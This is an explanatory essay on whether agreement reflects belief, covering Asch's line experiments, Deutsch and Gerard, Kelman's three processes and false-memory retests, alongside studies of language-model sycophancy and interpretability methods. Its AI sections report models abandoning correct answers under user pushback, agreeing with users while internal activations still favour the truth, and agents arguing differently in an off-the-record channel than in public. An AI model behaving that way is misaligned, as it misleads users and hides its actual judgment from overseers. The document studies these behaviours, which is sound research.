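# Public compliance and private acceptance: whether people and language models believe what they agree to

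## What compliance and acceptance mean, and how each could be observed

Social psychologists distinguish two ways of giving in to other people's opinions. Suppose a committee member thinks a proposal is bad but votes for it after the chair speaks in its favor. Her vote alone doesn't show whether she still thinks the proposal is bad. If she does, this is compliance, which means agreeing outwardly while privately keeping one's earlier judgment. If the chair changed her mind, it is acceptance, which means agreeing outwardly because one's private judgment has changed.

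Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra". The user objects that it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. The model's internal computation may still favour Canberra while its text names Sydney, or the objection may have changed the computation so that it no longer favours Canberra.

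### Influence and its outcomes

Psychologists still describe the pressures that produce compliance and acceptance with two terms that Deutsch and Gerard introduced in 1955 in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Normative influence is pressure to agree in order to gain approval or avoid disapproval, as when a committee member fears the chair's displeasure. Informational influence is a change of judgment that occurs because a person takes what others say "as evidence about reality", as when the committee member reasons that the chair has run twenty such projects and probably knows best. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two usually occur together, though each can occur without the other. People say things they don't believe in order to fit in, and a person can take an opponent's statement as good evidence without any wish to agree with him.

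*Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) summarises the standard account, in which normative influence mostly produces compliance and informational influence mostly produces acceptance. These pairings are only approximate. For example, someone may come to share the chair's views out of admiration. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) calls this identification and lists it alongside compliance and internalization.

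A person can agree or disagree with a source outwardly, and can also agree or disagree with it privately, which gives four possibilities. Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald (2013), in *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response*, trace this scheme to a 1965 model by the psychologist Vernon Allen, which assumes that the person initially disagreed with the source.

| | Privately still disagrees | Privately now agrees |
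|---|---|---|
| **Outwardly disagrees** | Independence: she votes against the proposal and still thinks it is bad | Concealed acceptance: the chair has convinced her, but she votes against it anyway |
| **Outwardly agrees** | Compliance: she votes for it and still thinks it is bad | Acceptance: she votes for it because the chair has convinced her |

Allen didn't name concealed acceptance, probably because he knew of no examples. Later reviews found many. Nail and colleagues call it "paradoxical anti-compliance", in which people are persuaded by the content of a message but, under social pressure, prefer not to show it. The four cells also don't show how far someone moves. A person can move halfway towards the group in public and not at all in private, much as a model might reply that Sydney and Canberra both have a claim to be Australia's capital.

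With people, an experimenter can separate compliance from acceptance by varying who hears the answer. A participant who hears the group and then answers in private has little approval to gain by agreeing, so Sowden and colleagues treat any shift that remains in private as acceptance, and any further shift in public as compliance. Suppose someone alone would rate the brightness of a square at 50. After hearing others say 70, she types 55 in private and says 62 in front of the group. Five points of the shift are acceptance and seven are compliance. Researchers have mostly used this subtraction to reinterpret Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which about a third of people's answers followed a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* describes private acceptance as the more general and enduring change, so an accepted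 opinion should still be there when the person is asked later or among different people.

The remedy for a wrong answer depends on whether the person merely complied or accepted it. A committee member who merely complied with the chair still holds her objection, and a secret ballot would reveal it. If she accepted the chair's opinion, she would repeat it even in confidence, and only new evidence or a better sense of when the chair deserves trust would correct her. Similarly, if a model that has switched to Sydney still computes its original answer, the remedy is to recover that answer. Otherwise, the remedy is to prevent the user's remark from displacing it in the first place.

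### Capitulation in language models

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that social sycophancy, such as excessive praise, need not involve any change in the model's underlying judgment. This section concerns a narrower case, capitulation, in which a model that answers correctly without pressure gives a wrong answer once the user disagrees or states a wrong opinion. The two main forms of pressure are a stated opinion, in which the user names a wrong answer ("I believe it is Sydney"), and bare pushback, which only expresses doubt ("Are you sure?").

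Training on human approval can reward this behaviour. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) reports an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of roughly 15,000 such comparisons, which estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6 per cent. This clearly resembles normative influence, but it does not settle whether models comply or accept. Raters see only the text, so they would reward the answer "Sydney" equally whether the model's computation still favoured Canberra or had shifted to Sydney too. Approval training could therefore produce either compliance or acceptance.

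In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) measured how often models give in when a user challenges their answer. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, was genuine. After the first verdict, the user either wrote "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" or told the model that it was wrong and that the opposite verdict was true.

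| Model | Right at first (%) | Any reversal after "Are you sure?" (%) | Any reversal after contradiction (%) | Right to wrong after contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73.5 | 8.5 | 24.5 | 18.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 56.0 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.0 | 9.5 | 31.5 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.0 | 7.5 | 26.0 | 19.5 |
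| DeepSeek V3 | 51.5 | 11.0 | 34.0 | 27.5 |

Neutral doubt reversed 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts, and explicit contradiction reversed 15 to 34 per cent. Only the last column shows capitulation in the strict sense, because the user contradicted every verdict, including the mistaken ones. That column gives percentages of all 200 reviews. As percentages of the verdicts that were right at first, its figures range from about 23 per cent (GPT-4.1) to 53 per cent (V3).

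These figures should be read with some caution. On average, 19.4 per cent of verdicts went from right to wrong and 6.1 per cent from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a loss of 6.3. The task is also poorly suited to telling compliance from acceptance. People do only slightly better than chance at it, as did V3, and a model that is guessing has no earlier judgment that it could keep while outwardly agreeing.

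Trivia questions provide a cleaner test. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested eight small models from the Qwen and Llama families, whose internals can be inspected. Under pushback that ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to claims that an expert disagreed, the models changed between 15 per cent (Qwen2.5-14B) and 44 per cent (Llama-3.2-3B) of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B lost 18.3 per cent of its right answers but also corrected 19.4 per cent of its wrong ones, so a model that never gave way would leave more of its mistakes uncorrected.

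Models seem to give in more often when a user states a wrong answer than when a user only disagrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two relevant results from 2025. In one study, models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7 per cent of medical and mathematical cases after a user disagreed. In another, models agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time, averaged over seven model families, when the user wrote a sentence of the form "I believe the answer is X". The studies used different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

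All six of Jittham's models are well behind the current frontier. The best evidence on newer models measures something slightly different. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used 32 prompts for each of 349 propositions, some sceptical and some credulous, and had other models judge how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's confidence on the user's, with both in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true). A score of zero means that the reply's confidence does not change with the user's. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1 (statistically indistinguishable from zero), GPT-5.6 Sol 7, Grok 4.6 14, Gemini 3.7 Flash 16 and GLM-5.2 28. At GLM-5.2's slope of 0.28, if a user's confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the model's would rise from 50 to about 65 per cent. Every model scored higher when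 the user assigned a task that presupposed the claim instead of discussing it, and even Claude Fable 5 rose to 19.

These slopes come from single exchanges in which the model has no first answer to abandon, so they don't measure how often models capitulate. They do suggest that most current models still defer to users, and that the amount of deference varies greatly between developers.

### Three stand-ins for a private judgment

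A person can leave the room and be asked again. A model has no obvious private side, and researchers use three substitutes.

One way to look for private acceptance in a model is to see what it writes when told that nobody is listening. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), models debated whether a coalition should endorse a bill, and answered both publicly and in an off-the-record channel. They raised the bill's weak enforcement in both channels, but used it publicly as part of a tactical case for endorsement and off the record as a reason to oppose. This is the closest match to the human experiments, though an imperfect one. A partition removes a person's audience, whereas "off the record" is just another phrase in the model's input, and the model may respond with the sort of text that usually follows such a phrase.

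Researchers can also ask again without the pressure. Someone whom the chair has persuaded still holds the new opinion afterwards, but a model in a fresh conversation has no trace of the earlier conversation. It will normally answer "Canberra" again, which shows that it can still produce the answer but not whether it was still computing that answer under pressure. A more informative test keeps the disputed claim in the prompt and removes only the social reason to agree. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) did something close to this by replacing a prompt written in the tone of a casual friend. Agreement fell to 5 per cent under neutral framing and 2 per cent under expert framing. The friendly tone had clearly been causing the model to agree, although without it the model declined to endorse either side rather than giving the right answer.

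The third substitute is what can be read from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the activations correctly distinguish Canberra from Sydney while the output names Sydney, the model has latent knowledge, which is information that can be read from its activations but is not stated in its output. This approach does not rely on the model's own account, but it requires some technical tools.

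### Tools for reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. At the position just before the answer about Australia, a middle layer might add numbers that favour "Canberra" and a later layer might add numbers that favour "Sydney". The final total determines the word.

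An attention head is a small component that moves information from one position to another. One head might carry "Sydney" from the user's objection to the place where the reply begins. Even small models have hundreds of attention heads.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. A researcher could record the activations for a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, then fit a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the false statements. If the sum is also high while the model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model may be representing its own statement as false. The pattern of numbers that a method like this finds is called a direction.

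The logit lens takes a middle layer's activations and applies the model's last step, which scores every possible next word. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. If Canberra leads at layer 15 and Sydney at layer 30, the right answer formed and later layers displaced it. If Canberra never leads, the right answer may never have formed, though the lens can be inaccurate at early layers, whose activations are not yet in the form the last step uses.

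Probes and the lens only read activations, so researchers have to change activations to find out what causes an answer. In activation patching, they run the model twice, with and without the user's objection, and copy some activations from one run into the other. If copying in the layer-12 activations from the run without the objection changes "Sydney" back to "Canberra", then the objection affected the answer through those activations.

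Ablation removes a component or direction from a model to see what depends on it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identified attention heads that matter both when a model gives in to a user and when it states a falsehood. Setting those heads to zero in the small model Gemma-2-2B barely changed its accuracy at evaluating facts (70 per cent against 69), so the model does not need them to tell true from false.

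Ablation is also a check on probes, which can detect information in a model's activations that the model does not use. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that separates cases where a model is about to abandon its answer from cases where it is about to keep it. They found one in Qwen2.5-7B, and removing it cut the share of abandoned answers from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found a weaker direction that still predicted the outcome better than chance, but removing it had no detectable effect.

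Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to shift its behaviour one way. A researcher might average the activations for cases where the model held to "Canberra" and for cases where it gave way, subtract the second average from the first, and add the difference to the activations while the model generates its next reply. Steering can change behaviour it was not meant to change. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steering against sycophancy also reduced the model's agreement with correct statements on hard factual questions, from 100 to 70 per cent under neutral framing.

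## Asch's line judgments, with and without an audience

Asch chose a task with an obvious right answer, so that a wrong answer would almost certainly be due to other people's influence. He ran it with 123 male students at three American colleges (*Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch, 1956). The experiment is still the standard example of conformity, although later accounts differ on whether his subjects believed the answers they gave.

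### The line task

Seven to nine young men sat in two rows in a classroom. The experimenter placed two cards in front of them, one with a single vertical line and one with three lines numbered 1 to 3. Each man in turn called out the number of the line that was as long as the single line. All but one were confederates, students who had rehearsed their part. The real subject sat in the second-to-last seat, so he heard almost everyone else answer before he spoke.

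The group judged 18 pairs of cards. The confederates answered correctly on six, and Asch put two of these first so that the confederates would seem trustworthy. On the other twelve, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line. On the first critical trial, the single line was 3 inches long and the confederates chose a line of 3¾ inches. On later trials they were wrong by as much as 1¾ inches. They had instructions to speak clearly and not to argue with the subject, look at him or act surprised at his answers.

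Asch also had 37 other students write down their answers without knowing anyone else's. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes on the critical comparisons, and the error rate for the whole group was below 1 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent among the subjects who heard the confederates. When the confederates were right, those subjects made three mistakes in 738 answers.

The average conceals large differences between subjects.

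| Wrong answers on the 12 critical trials | Subjects | Share of subjects (%) | Share of all wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 35 | 28 | 15 |
| 4 to 7 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 8 to 11 | 29 | 24 | 48 |
| All 12 | 6 | 5 | 13 |

About a quarter of the subjects never yielded. The 35 who were wrong on eight or more trials gave about three fifths of all the wrong answers, so how to interpret the 36.8 per cent error rate depends largely on what those men were thinking.

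Subjects usually settled into a pattern of answering early. Of the 94 who ever went along with the group, more than half had done so by the second critical trial. The second half of the session used the same cards as the first, and the average number of wrong answers rose only from 2.11 to 2.29. Asch thought that subjects felt bound to stay consistent with what they had already said in public. If so, a wrong answer late in the session may reflect the subject's earlier answers as much as any fresh judgment of the lines.

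Some subjects gave wrong answers that were less extreme than the confederates'. On four critical trials, one of the wrong lines was between the correct line and the confederates' choice in length. Subjects picked this intermediate line in 49 of their 178 wrong answers on those trials. On two other trials, the less extreme wrong line was too short while the confederates' line was too long, and subjects picked it only once in 81 wrong answers. Asch concluded that subjects who chose the intermediate line were compromising between what they saw and what they heard. We can't tell from the answers alone whether a subject who compromised had partly changed his mind or was only trying to disagree less conspicuously.

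Textbooks usually present Asch's results as showing how readily people conform. Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, reports a survey by the psychologist Richard Griggs of 20 introductory textbooks. Fourteen gave the share of answers that followed the majority, and only one gave the larger share that did not. Sixteen mentioned that about 75 per cent of subjects yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95 per cent resisted at least once.

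Griggs's complaint is fair, since Asch himself emphasised that most answers were correct and that what the subjects could see influenced them more than the majority did. But the number of correct answers is no better a measure of private belief than the number of wrong ones, and only one of the 20 textbooks mentioned the interviews in which Asch tried to find out what his subjects had believed.

### What the subjects said afterwards

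Each subject had an individual interview immediately after the session. The interviewer first asked about doubts and temptations without revealing the trick, and then explained it. Subjects who had been wrong six times or more also saw some of the cards again, and this time they all judged the lines correctly.

Asch described three forms of yielding, which later writers usually call distortion of perception, of judgment and of action.

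In distortion of perception, the subject yielded apparently without knowing it. Asch had earlier described a man who went along with the majority on every trial but one and maintained, apparently sincerely, that he had never given an answer he believed to be wrong. Asch himself saw no other case that extreme, though his associates reported a few. He suspected that these men had tried to see what the majority saw, become confused, and adopted the majority's answer without noticing. He doubted that the lines had actually looked different to them.

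Asch used "distortion of judgment" to describe subjects who decided that the group was right and they were wrong. One was a 20-year-old who answered wrongly ten times. He had poor physical coordination and was used to doing badly in tests of physical skill. He still saw the lines clearly in his own way. "Often mine still looked best, but I figured they were right," he said.

In distortion of action, the subject saw the lines clearly, did not assume that the group knew better, and went along to avoid standing out. Asch's "classic example" was a man who was wrong eight times. He said the group's answers still looked wrong to him, that he feared alienating people, and that his main concern was to merge into the group.

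Popular accounts often treat nearly all the yielding as distortion of action. Simply Psychology, a teaching website, states that Asch's participants knew the correct answer and gave the wrong one to avoid looking foolish. Jarrett similarly writes that many were certain all along that the group was wrong. Asch himself is less definite. He places perceptual yielding "among the rarest" of the reactions, but he does not say how many subjects were in the other two categories, and he notes that many did not fit clearly into any category because they gave several reasons, some contradictory. When the interviewer asked why he had followed the group, even the subject who is the classic example of distortion of action first answered that he had probably been wrong.

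There is evidence for both of the more common forms of yielding. Asch thought the most compelling reason for yielding was probably that subjects could not bear to appear different, which suggests distortion of action. But those who yielded most seem to have really doubted their own judgment. The interviewer asked 94 subjects whether, when they disagreed with the group, they had felt that a ruler would prove them right. Of those who had never yielded, 87 per cent said yes, compared with 41 per cent of those who had been wrong 8 to 11 times. Someone who knew all along that the group was wrong should have had no trouble saying yes. The question did not cover the trials on which these men had yielded, but they are unlikely to have been more confident then.

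Distortion of action is clearly compliance, and distortion of perception is acceptance, at least if the few men who reported it were telling the truth. Distortion of judgment is also acceptance, though less obviously. Another subject who was wrong eight times described his state of mind as "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong". The line looked the same to him as before, but he had changed his mind about its length. So a lingering impression of the right answer doesn't prove that someone is merely complying, because he may have decided not to trust that impression.

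Some of the correct answers are also misleading. Asch found subjects who were convinced the majority was right but still reported what they saw, and counting them as independent overstates how much people trusted their own eyes. One 18-year-old, who yielded only once, thought the others were probably correct but otherwise kept to his own answers because "the experiment required an accurate answer". These men come close to concealed acceptance, although a sense of honesty, not social pressure, kept them from agreeing aloud.

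Asch acknowledged weaknesses in these interviews. The interviewers revised the questions as the study went on and skipped some of them, so only part of the sample answered any one question. They also excluded subjects who had definitely suspected a trick, and these were the people least likely to take the group's answers as evidence.

The most serious problem is that the subjects had reasons to misreport. The interviewer asked 58 of them how often they had gone along against their own first choice. Almost everyone who had yielded gave too low a number, by four on average, and men who had yielded ten or twelve times often admitted to one or two. Another 49 subjects were asked how often they had *disagreed* with the group, and their answers were too low by less than one on average, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the larger error. Asch attributed most of the difference to an unwillingness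 to admit something unpleasant.

This reluctance could distort the reported reasons in either direction. A man who went along to avoid embarrassment might say he had thought the group was right, and once he learned that the group had been wrong on purpose, a man who had been persuaded might say he had known the right answer all along. Some subjects looked at the cards again and could not believe what they had said 15 or 20 minutes earlier. Asch could not tell whether they had been confused during the session or had yielded knowingly and then hidden it from themselves.

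### Removing the audience

Asch also ran versions of the task in which one confederate answered correctly, and others in which the subject wrote his answers privately. He found much less yielding in both. The private version is more informative about whether subjects believed the answers they gave, because they still heard everyone else's answers and only their own were hidden. An ally doesn't help to separate compliance from acceptance, because he makes it less embarrassing to disagree but also gives the subject evidence that he is seeing the lines correctly.

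Deutsch and Gerard extended this idea in 1955 with 101 students from psychology courses at New York University. Each student judged two series of 18 cards. In one series the lines stayed in view. In the other the experimenter removed them about three seconds before the first answer, so everyone had to judge from memory. The others gave the same wrong answer on 12 cards in each series, for a total of 24 critical trials.

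In the face-to-face condition, the student sat with three confederates and answered aloud, much as in Asch's version. In the anonymous condition, four real students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each believed that he was Subject No. 3 and that lights on his panel showed the choices of the other three. But an accomplice of the experimenter controlled the lights, which showed the same pattern of right and wrong answers that the confederates gave.

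Some of the anonymous students also had a reason to care about the others. The experimenter told them that their group was one of twenty, and that each member of the five groups with the fewest mistakes would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play.

In the remaining conditions, students wrote down their own judgment before learning what the others had chosen. Some signed the sheet and knew the experimenter would collect it. Others left it unsigned and threw it away afterwards. A third group used a Magic Pad, a toy tablet that clears when the user lifts its plastic cover, and erased each judgment after giving their answer.

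| Condition | Students | Errors, lines in view (of 12) | Errors, from memory (of 12) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, nothing written | 13 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous, nothing written | 13 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, group reward, nothing written | 15 | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, Magic Pad | 11 | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Face to face, unsigned sheet | 12 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
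| Anonymous, unsigned sheet | 11 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Face to face, signed sheet | 13 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous, signed sheet | 13 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.38 |

When students wrote nothing down, anonymity reduced the average number of errors in the direction of the majority from 7.08 to 5.92. By the reasoning that Sowden and colleagues later made explicit, the 1.16 errors that disappeared measure normative influence, and the 5.92 that remained measure informational influence. About a sixth of the yielding would then be compliance and the rest acceptance, which is almost the reverse of the popular account.

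Deutsch and Gerard argued that we should expect reasonable people to make the remaining errors. People learn from birth that what others see is usually a good guide to what is there. If a measuring instrument that a person believed to be infallible contradicted his eyes, he might well doubt his eyes, and a desire for approval could hardly be the reason. A unanimous group looking at the same lines can persuade someone in the same way.

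The inference is sound in one respect. Students who could not see each other still followed a plainly wrong majority on nearly a quarter of the critical trials when the lines were in view, while Asch's students who judged alone made almost no errors on similar cards. Deutsch and Gerard relied on Asch's comparison group and had none of their own, but differences between the two samples could not explain so large a gap. The memory series has no such baseline, and some of the errors in it may be lapses of memory.

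The division into a sixth and five sixths is much less secure. One reason is that the anonymity was incomplete. Questionnaires showed that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous to the others, so the partitions mainly spared them the sight of the others' reactions. The experimenter was also collecting their answers, and several of Asch's subjects had said that they went along so as not to spoil his results. Some of the 5.92 errors are therefore probably normative after all.

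The error could also run in the other direction, because a row of lights may be less convincing than three people visibly looking at the same card. If so, the partitions weakened informational influence too, and part of the drop of 1.16 was not normative.

The drop may not be reliable. Deutsch and Gerard report it as significant at the .001 level, but they report only the .05 level for a larger difference of 2.02 errors between the anonymous and Magic Pad conditions, which had groups of similar size. This is probably because the test of the smaller difference used an estimate of variation among students that came partly from conditions in which hardly anyone made errors. Deutsch and Gerard do not report the variation within each condition, but if their students varied as much as Asch's did, a difference of 1.16 errors between two groups of 13 could easily be chance. With the lines in view,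 as in Asch's task, the difference was only 0.23. The face-to-face average was higher in all three comparisons, so some effect of the audience is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

The group reward more than doubled the errors, from 5.92 to 12.47, even though the students were still behind partitions. Seven of the fifteen said without prompting that they felt obliged to the others, whereas no one in the ordinary anonymous condition did. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that belonging to a group greatly increases normative influence. If so, a partition does not remove that influence, and a private answer can still be compliance.

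But every wrong answer counted against the group, so a student who wanted to help the others should have contradicted them unless he thought they were more likely to be right. Part of the increase may therefore be informational, with the prize making students more anxious about their own mistakes and readier to rely on three people who agreed. Deutsch and Gerard assumed that students in both conditions would find the others equally trustworthy, but they did not measure this.

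Writing a judgment down first reduced errors far more than anonymity did. Even behind partitions, writing it on an unsigned sheet reduced errors from 5.92 to 1.37. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that these students felt almost as exposed as those who signed, because someone could still read the sheet. With the Magic Pad, it was clear that no one else would ever know what the student had written, but errors still fell by about a third, to 3.90.

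This reduction is hard to explain if the students were simply weighing evidence, because three opposing answers are equally strong evidence whether or not a student has already noted his own judgment. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that the pad kept students from misremembering their first judgment after seeing the others' choices, and made that judgment feel less tentative. Several of Asch's subjects had similarly told him that they learned to decide before the first man spoke and then stick to their decision, and he believed that this did a great deal to keep them independent. Some subjects thus seem to have yielded privately because they had not firmly made up their minds before hearing the others.

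The results from the signed-sheet condition are harder to interpret. A student who has handed in an answer has a reason to repeat it even if the others have since persuaded him, so some students who answered correctly may have privately accepted the group's wrong answer.

Deutsch and Gerard also found that students yielded somewhat more when judging from memory than with the lines in view, averaging 2.60 errors against 2.20 across 99 students. This difference doesn't show which kind of influence was at work, because they expected uncertainty to strengthen both. A person who is unsure relies more on other people's opinions, and is also less committed to his own, so the wish to fit in sways him more easily. Students who began with the memory series made more errors overall (5.71 against 4.12), which again suggests that giving in once makes it easier to give in later.

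### Replications and paid answers

Asch's rate of yielding has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with five confederates and found that subjects were wrong on 33 per cent of the critical trials. They also cite a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith of 44 close copies, which found an average of 25 per cent, and a 2019 study by Ušto and colleagues in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which found 35 per cent. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* notes that 59 per cent of the participants in the Bosnian study conformed at least once. Among Asch's subjects 76 per cent did, so a similar average can come from fewer people yielding more often.

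Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, say that replications have varied in success, and cite mixed results from a version whose task was more ambiguous than comparing unequal lines. In the Bern study, Franzen and Mader deliberately made some of the lines hard to tell apart, and no one judged the lines alone, so a few of the errors may be honest mistakes. Error rates on the critical trials ranged from 10 to 47 per cent.

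Franzen and Mader then asked the same subjects five questions about Swiss politics, such as whether trade unions should have more power. On that question, 72 per cent of subjects said yes when the confederates said yes, and 29 per cent did when the confederates said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Opinions are evidently no harder to shift than judgments of length, at least in public. The subjects answered aloud, and Franzen and Mader did not ask them again in private, so it is unknown how many had changed their minds.

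The most useful addition in the Bern study was payment for correct answers. Franzen and Mader randomly assigned about half of the 202 subjects in their analysis to receive one Swiss franc for each. Payment gives subjects who are only complying a reason to stop giving answers they know are wrong, but gives those who believe the group no reason to change. It reduced the error rate from 33 to 25 per cent, so about a quarter of the yielding was probably compliance that people would give up for a franc. The rest could be acceptance, or compliance by people who would rather lose a franc than contradict five others aloud.

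Other studies of payment appear to contradict each other. In a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, a chance to win $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task, to 15 per cent, but increased it on a hard one. Bhanot and Williamson found that people answering online trivia questions chose the most popular answer more often when they were paid for correct answers. In a study by Fujita and Mori, conformity disappeared when individuals could earn a reward, though that condition had only ten people.

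Franzen and Mader call this evidence inconclusive, and the smaller studies certainly are. But the difficulty of the task might explain much of the disagreement. Payment gives people a reason to say the right answer when they can see it for themselves. When they can't, the majority is often the best evidence they have, so someone who wants to be right has good reason to follow it.

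## Whether the change lasts: Kelman's questionnaires, false memories and forced statements

Partitions and payments change the pressure on people at the moment they answer. Researchers can also wait until the pressure has gone and ask again. Someone who repeats the group's answer a week later, with nobody watching and no reason to trust the group, is probably not just complying. Waiting also shows which private opinions are short-lived. Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous condition could not show this, because their students answered moments after learning what the others had chosen.

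### Kelman's three processes

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman began with the usual two categories, public conformity and private acceptance. He recalls that religious conversion, "brainwashing" and psychotherapy made him dissatisfied with them. People in these situations do come to believe something new, but the belief stays separate from the rest of their values and depends on other people's support. He therefore split acceptance into identification and internalization, and kept compliance as a third process.

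Each process has its own motive and its own source of power. In compliance, a person agrees in order to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. The influencer's power comes from controlling things the person needs. If a committee's chair decides on promotions, a member may support his proposal whenever he could find out how she voted, a condition Kelman calls surveillance.

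In identification, a person adopts an opinion to maintain a relationship that is part of how she sees herself. The influencer's power is attractiveness, by which Kelman means any quality that makes the relationship desirable. A committee member who thinks of herself as the chair's protégée may sincerely share his views even when he is away, but only while the relationship is salient, meaning that something has brought it to mind.

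In internalization, a person adopts an opinion because it fits her own values. The influencer's power comes from credibility, which combines expertise and trustworthiness. If the chair convinces the committee member that his proposal will prevent waste, and she cares about waste, she will tend to support it whenever the issue comes up, whether or not she thinks of the chair. Other values may still outweigh her concern about waste.

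In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, Kelman (1958) tested the theory on first-year students at a black college in the United States, around the time of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Each student heard one of four recorded interviews. In all four, the speaker argued that some private black colleges should stay all-black even if the Court ruled against segregation. Most of the students opposed this position.

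The speaker's apparent identity varied. One speaker ran a foundation that gave the college money, and he implied that colleges which disagreed with him might lose it. Another was a student leader at a prominent black university who presented his opinion as the view of students like the listeners. The third was a history professor and an expert on minorities. The fourth, for comparison, was an ordinary citizen with no particular power, appeal or expertise.

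The students then filled in three questionnaires. They signed the first and knew that the speaker would see it. The second was anonymous, but they completed it straight afterwards, with the speaker still fresh in their minds. One to two weeks later, they completed the third, also anonymously, in a setting with no visible connection to the speaker. The results matched the theory's predictions.

| Speaker's source of power | Signed, for the speaker to see | Anonymous, straight afterwards | Anonymous, one to two weeks later |
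|---|---|---|---|
| Control of money | Opinion shifted | Shift gone | Shift gone |
| Attractiveness | Opinion shifted | Opinion shifted | Shift gone |
| Credibility | Opinion shifted | Opinion shifted | Opinion shifted |

The second row is a problem for any test that relies on privacy alone. Students who heard the student leader agreed with him when they answered anonymously, so the subtraction that Sowden and colleagues use would count their shift as acceptance. They had no audience to please, so in that sense they did accept his view, but only while they were thinking about him. Privacy and persistence therefore have to be tested separately.

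The experiment doesn't fully establish why the shift disappeared. By the third questionnaire, time had passed and the students were no longer thinking about the speaker, so they may have forgotten what he said. The professor's listeners had just as long to forget and did not change back, which counts against this explanation, but his argument may have been more memorable. Kelman also used only one speaker for each source of power, so other differences between the four men could have contributed.

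The professor's listeners also may not have internalized his opinion in Kelman's sense. A student might have believed him only because experts are usually right. Such informational influence could last for weeks without the opinion becoming connected to the student's own values.

A later experiment by Kelman tested this distinction more directly. Participants heard a talk in favour of a new science education programme. One version linked support for the programme to groups the listeners liked, and opposition to groups they disliked. Another explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility. Opinions formed after the second version depended less on thinking about the speaker, were more complex, and were more likely to carry over to other issues. Asking about related issues as well as the original one therefore helps to show whether someone has internalized an opinion.

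### False memories after the group is discredited

When people answered Kelman's last questionnaire, the speaker was gone, but they still had the reasons he had given. A stricter test is to tell people that the source was worthless and then ask them again. *Following the crowd* (Edelson, Sharot and colleagues, 2011) applied this test to people's memories of a film.

Participants watched a documentary in groups of five and answered questions about it individually a few days later. They then returned to answer the questions again in a brain scanner. This time, before answering, they saw made-up answers that they believed came from the four people who had watched with them. On some questions that the participant had earlier answered correctly and confidently, all four of these answers were wrong. Participants followed the group on about 68 per cent of these questions.

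A week later the experimenters told the participants that the answers they had seen in the scanner had been random, and asked them to rely on their own memory. Participants went back to the right answer in about 59 per cent of the cases where they had followed the group, and repeated the group's mistake in the other 41 per cent.

The persistent errors thus made up about 28 per cent of all the questions on which the group had been wrong (41 per cent of 68 per cent). *Social Conformity in Autism*, a later study with the same kind of retest, found nearly the same rate in 22 people without autism (27.0 per cent) and 22 autistic people (28.1 per cent). The result doesn't seem limited to one group of participants.

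It is tempting to count the errors that reverted as compliance and those that persisted as acceptance. Neither half of this is quite right.

Some participants who reverted had probably believed the group. Suppose a woman remembers that a character in the film wore a red coat, sees that four other viewers say it was blue, and concludes that she was mistaken. When she learns that the four answers were random, she no longer has a reason to doubt her memory and goes back to red. Because a reversal like hers does not show compliance, the 59 per cent is an upper limit on the share of yielding that was compliance, and the true share could be much lower.

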